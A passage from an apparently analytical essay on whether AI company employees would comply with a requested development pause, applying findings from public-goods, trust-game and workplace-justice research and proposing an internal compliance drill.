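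If AI staff resembled these students, proof that rivals had stopped would persuade many of them to pause even if they could gain by carrying on. The earlier calculation missed this because it did not count any wish to do one's share. But about three in ten would ignore the proof. Employees like the six students who cut back when others gave a lot might help while a pause was struggling, then return to work once so many others had joined that their own part seemed unnecessary.

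Most of the students who responded to others gave somewhat less than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues think this shortfall, together with the free riders, may explain why contributions usually fall when groups play repeatedly. If a share k of staff respond to others, each showing a fraction s of the average restraint they saw the week before, and everyone else shows none, average restraint is multiplied by ks each week. With k and s both at 0.9, it falls to about 43% of its starting level after four weeks. With k at 0.5, as in Zurich, and s still at 0.9, it falls to about 4%.

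Compliance is most likely to decline where a pause depends on daily self-control, for example if staff can still open a model they have agreed not to use. This risk gives an oversight body a reason to publish compliance figures early if they are good, since people who see high compliance in the first week have a higher level to match.

Penalties from colleagues can slow the decline in cooperation. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let participants pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Participants punished free riders heavily, although they gained nothing materially by it, and the punishment increased the further someone fell below the group's standard. Contributions were much higher when punishment was possible. At an AI company, colleagues might punish someone by snubbing them or criticizing them in a performance review.

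Colleagues can also punish the people who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities. Participants in some cities also punished people who had contributed generously, and punishment raised contributions much less there. If a team regards a pause as a betrayal, its members may shun an engineer who complies with it.

### The price of being let down by a person

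Conditional cooperators need to believe that others will do their part. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked whether people treat relying on others like any other bet. A player could keep $10 or hand it to a stranger, who then had $30 to divide. The stranger could return half the money, $15, or only $8, according to Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*. In a second version, chance decided between the same two outcomes. Players stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the risk.

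A player who cared only about her average earnings would take the risk if

15p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p must be above 2/7, or about 29%. Players demanded a higher probability when a person would decide than when chance would. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* reports that people generally asked for 30 to 40% from chance, and that the gap between the two versions was 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion. A larger study, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, generally found the same pattern across six countries, including China.

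An employee deciding whether to trust a rival company faces a similar choice. If she dreads being deceived, and the laboratory gap carries over, her 40% threshold in the earlier example might rise to 50–60%. She would then care why a rival's pause might fail. A rival whose agents kept running because of a software fault could gain as much ground as one whose executives had lied, but she would probably resent the fault less and be more willing to try again.

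One remedy is to reduce the loss from betrayal. *The Elasticity of Trust*, by Bohnet, Herrmann and Zeckhauser, reports that people's trust responded to the likelihood and cost of betrayal, more so in the United States and Switzerland than in Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Companies could agree that each may resume work as soon as an inspector confirms that another has broken the pause. If this cut L, her loss from pausing alone, from 2 to 1, her threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 before any allowance for betrayal aversion. But the rule could end a pause too easily if companies treated every minor breach as a reason to resume.

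### Checks that reassure and checks that offend

Inspection reduces the fear of betrayal, but staff can take it as a sign that nobody trusts them. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with a game in which one player had 120 points and chose how many to give to a second player, who received double the amount. Before that choice, the second player could either impose a minimum or leave the first player free to give any amount. When the minimum was 10 points, first players gave an average of 17.5 if it was imposed and 23 if it was not. Many saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave little more than they had to.

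Later results were less discouraging for inspectors. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with other groups of students and again found that control caused some resentment, but the resentment usually didn't outweigh the benefits of control.

The two lines of research predict opposite effects of inspection on compliance with a pause. Conditional cooperators would welcome a check, while people who meant to comply anyway might resent it. Suppose half the staff are conditional cooperators, and inspection raises the chance that each of them complies by 30 percentage points. Another fifth would have complied without inspection, and resentment lowers their chance by 30 points. Overall compliance rises by 0.5 × 30 − 0.2 × 30, or 9 points. If the two shares were reversed, it would fall by 9 points. These figures are hypothetical, but an oversight body could do harm by treating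 a committed safety team the same way as a team that had already tried to evade a pause.

The two effects conflict less than they seem to, because staff want reassurance about other companies and teams but take offence at checks on themselves. Falk and Kosfeld also found that players reacted less badly to a minimum imposed by the experimenters, which revealed nothing about what the other player thought of them. A check that applies to everyone, including executives, under a law or an agreement between companies should therefore offend staff less than one that a manager orders for a single team during a dispute. Inspectors could also start with computer records, which would clear most staff without questioning them.

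### Explanations and broken promises

How an employer presents a loss can change how staff react to it. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) studied two plants where a company had cut pay by 15% for ten weeks. Managers at one plant explained the cut fully and with evident regret, while managers at the other said little. Theft rose at both plants during the cut, but much more where managers had said little. This is one of the closer parallels to a pause, which is also a temporary loss that staff have not chosen. However, the two plants may have differed in other ways.

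*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt and colleagues, 2001), which combined 183 studies, similarly found that employees who thought decisions had been made fairly were more committed to their organisations and trusted them more. Most of these studies were surveys, so the link may partly reflect contented employees judging procedures generously. Still, an oversight body could apply the finding with little effort by publishing its evidence, hearing objections before it decides and admitting the pause's downsides. This would probably help most with staff who doubt its motives, while a researcher who has read the evidence and thinks it is wrong may only become surer of her view.

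Staff may also believe that a pause breaks a promise. Organisational psychologists use the term *psychological contract* for what employees think their employer owes them, written down or not. An engineer who joined to build the most advanced models could feel cheated by a pause, while a safety researcher who joined because the company said it would stop if necessary could feel cheated if the pause ended early.

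Zhao, Wayne and colleagues (2007) combined 51 studies in *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes*. Employees who thought their employer had broken its promises trusted it less, did somewhat worse work and were more inclined to leave, but there was no clear link between this belief and actually leaving. This suggests an oversight body would see more threats of resignation than resignations, and more half-hearted compliance than either. AI researchers may be an exception, since few employees in those studies could immediately get the same work at a rival company.

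### From strangers to colleagues with shares

The sums in these experiments were small. Milgram paid his volunteers $4.50, which they kept whatever they did, and the students in Zurich earned about $21 on average. An AI researcher who held $2 million in shares and thought a two-month lead would raise their value by 5% would believe she had $100,000 at stake in her company's decision to pause, so her financial incentive to oppose it would be far larger than any the students faced.

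Her reason to break the pause secretly is weaker than that figure implies. One engineer who keeps a job running adds little to the company's lead and risks her own position. Large shareholdings should therefore matter most when staff act together, for instance by pressing the board to withdraw a request. Milgram's volunteers could also walk out without losing anything, yet most in the original experiment obeyed to the end. Employees with salaries to lose would presumably find it harder to defy whoever could dismiss them, which again favours the chief executive over a committee that cannot dismiss them.

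Fischbacher and colleagues, who studied students in Zurich, predicted widespread free riding when people interact anonymously. But people in the same company see one another every day and remember who helped, so a pause might hold better within a company than these results imply. Staff at rival companies have much less contact with one another, so the results may be a fair guide to how they would behave.

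A survey of staff could test some of this, but its value would depend on the questions. When Milgram described his experiment to 40 adults, all of them predicted that they would stop before the end, but only 35% of the real volunteers had done so. The Zurich students filled in a hypothetical contribution table after their experiment, and their answers were almost identical to the ones that had counted for money. But they had just made the same decision for real, and AI employees facing an unexpected request would not have that experience. Even so, asking staff whether they would match their colleagues may be more useful than asking whether they would defy a boss.

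No published experiment or tabletop exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how AI company staff respond to a request to pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has run exercises in which players act as AI companies and governments racing to build advanced AI. Such exercises can reveal options that nobody had considered, but they are poor evidence of how ordinary engineers would respond to a pause request, because players usually decide for a whole company and don't risk their own jobs or shares.

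A company could learn more from a drill in which it asks staff to stop using a harmless internal model for a week. Some teams could receive the request from the oversight body and others from the chief executive. Half the teams in each group could also receive confirmed figures on how many colleagues had stopped. Usage records would show who had stopped and who had only said so. Staff would know that little was at stake, so the drill would probably overestimate compliance with a real pause. If many still kept using the model, the oversight body would have good reason to insist on a central switch.
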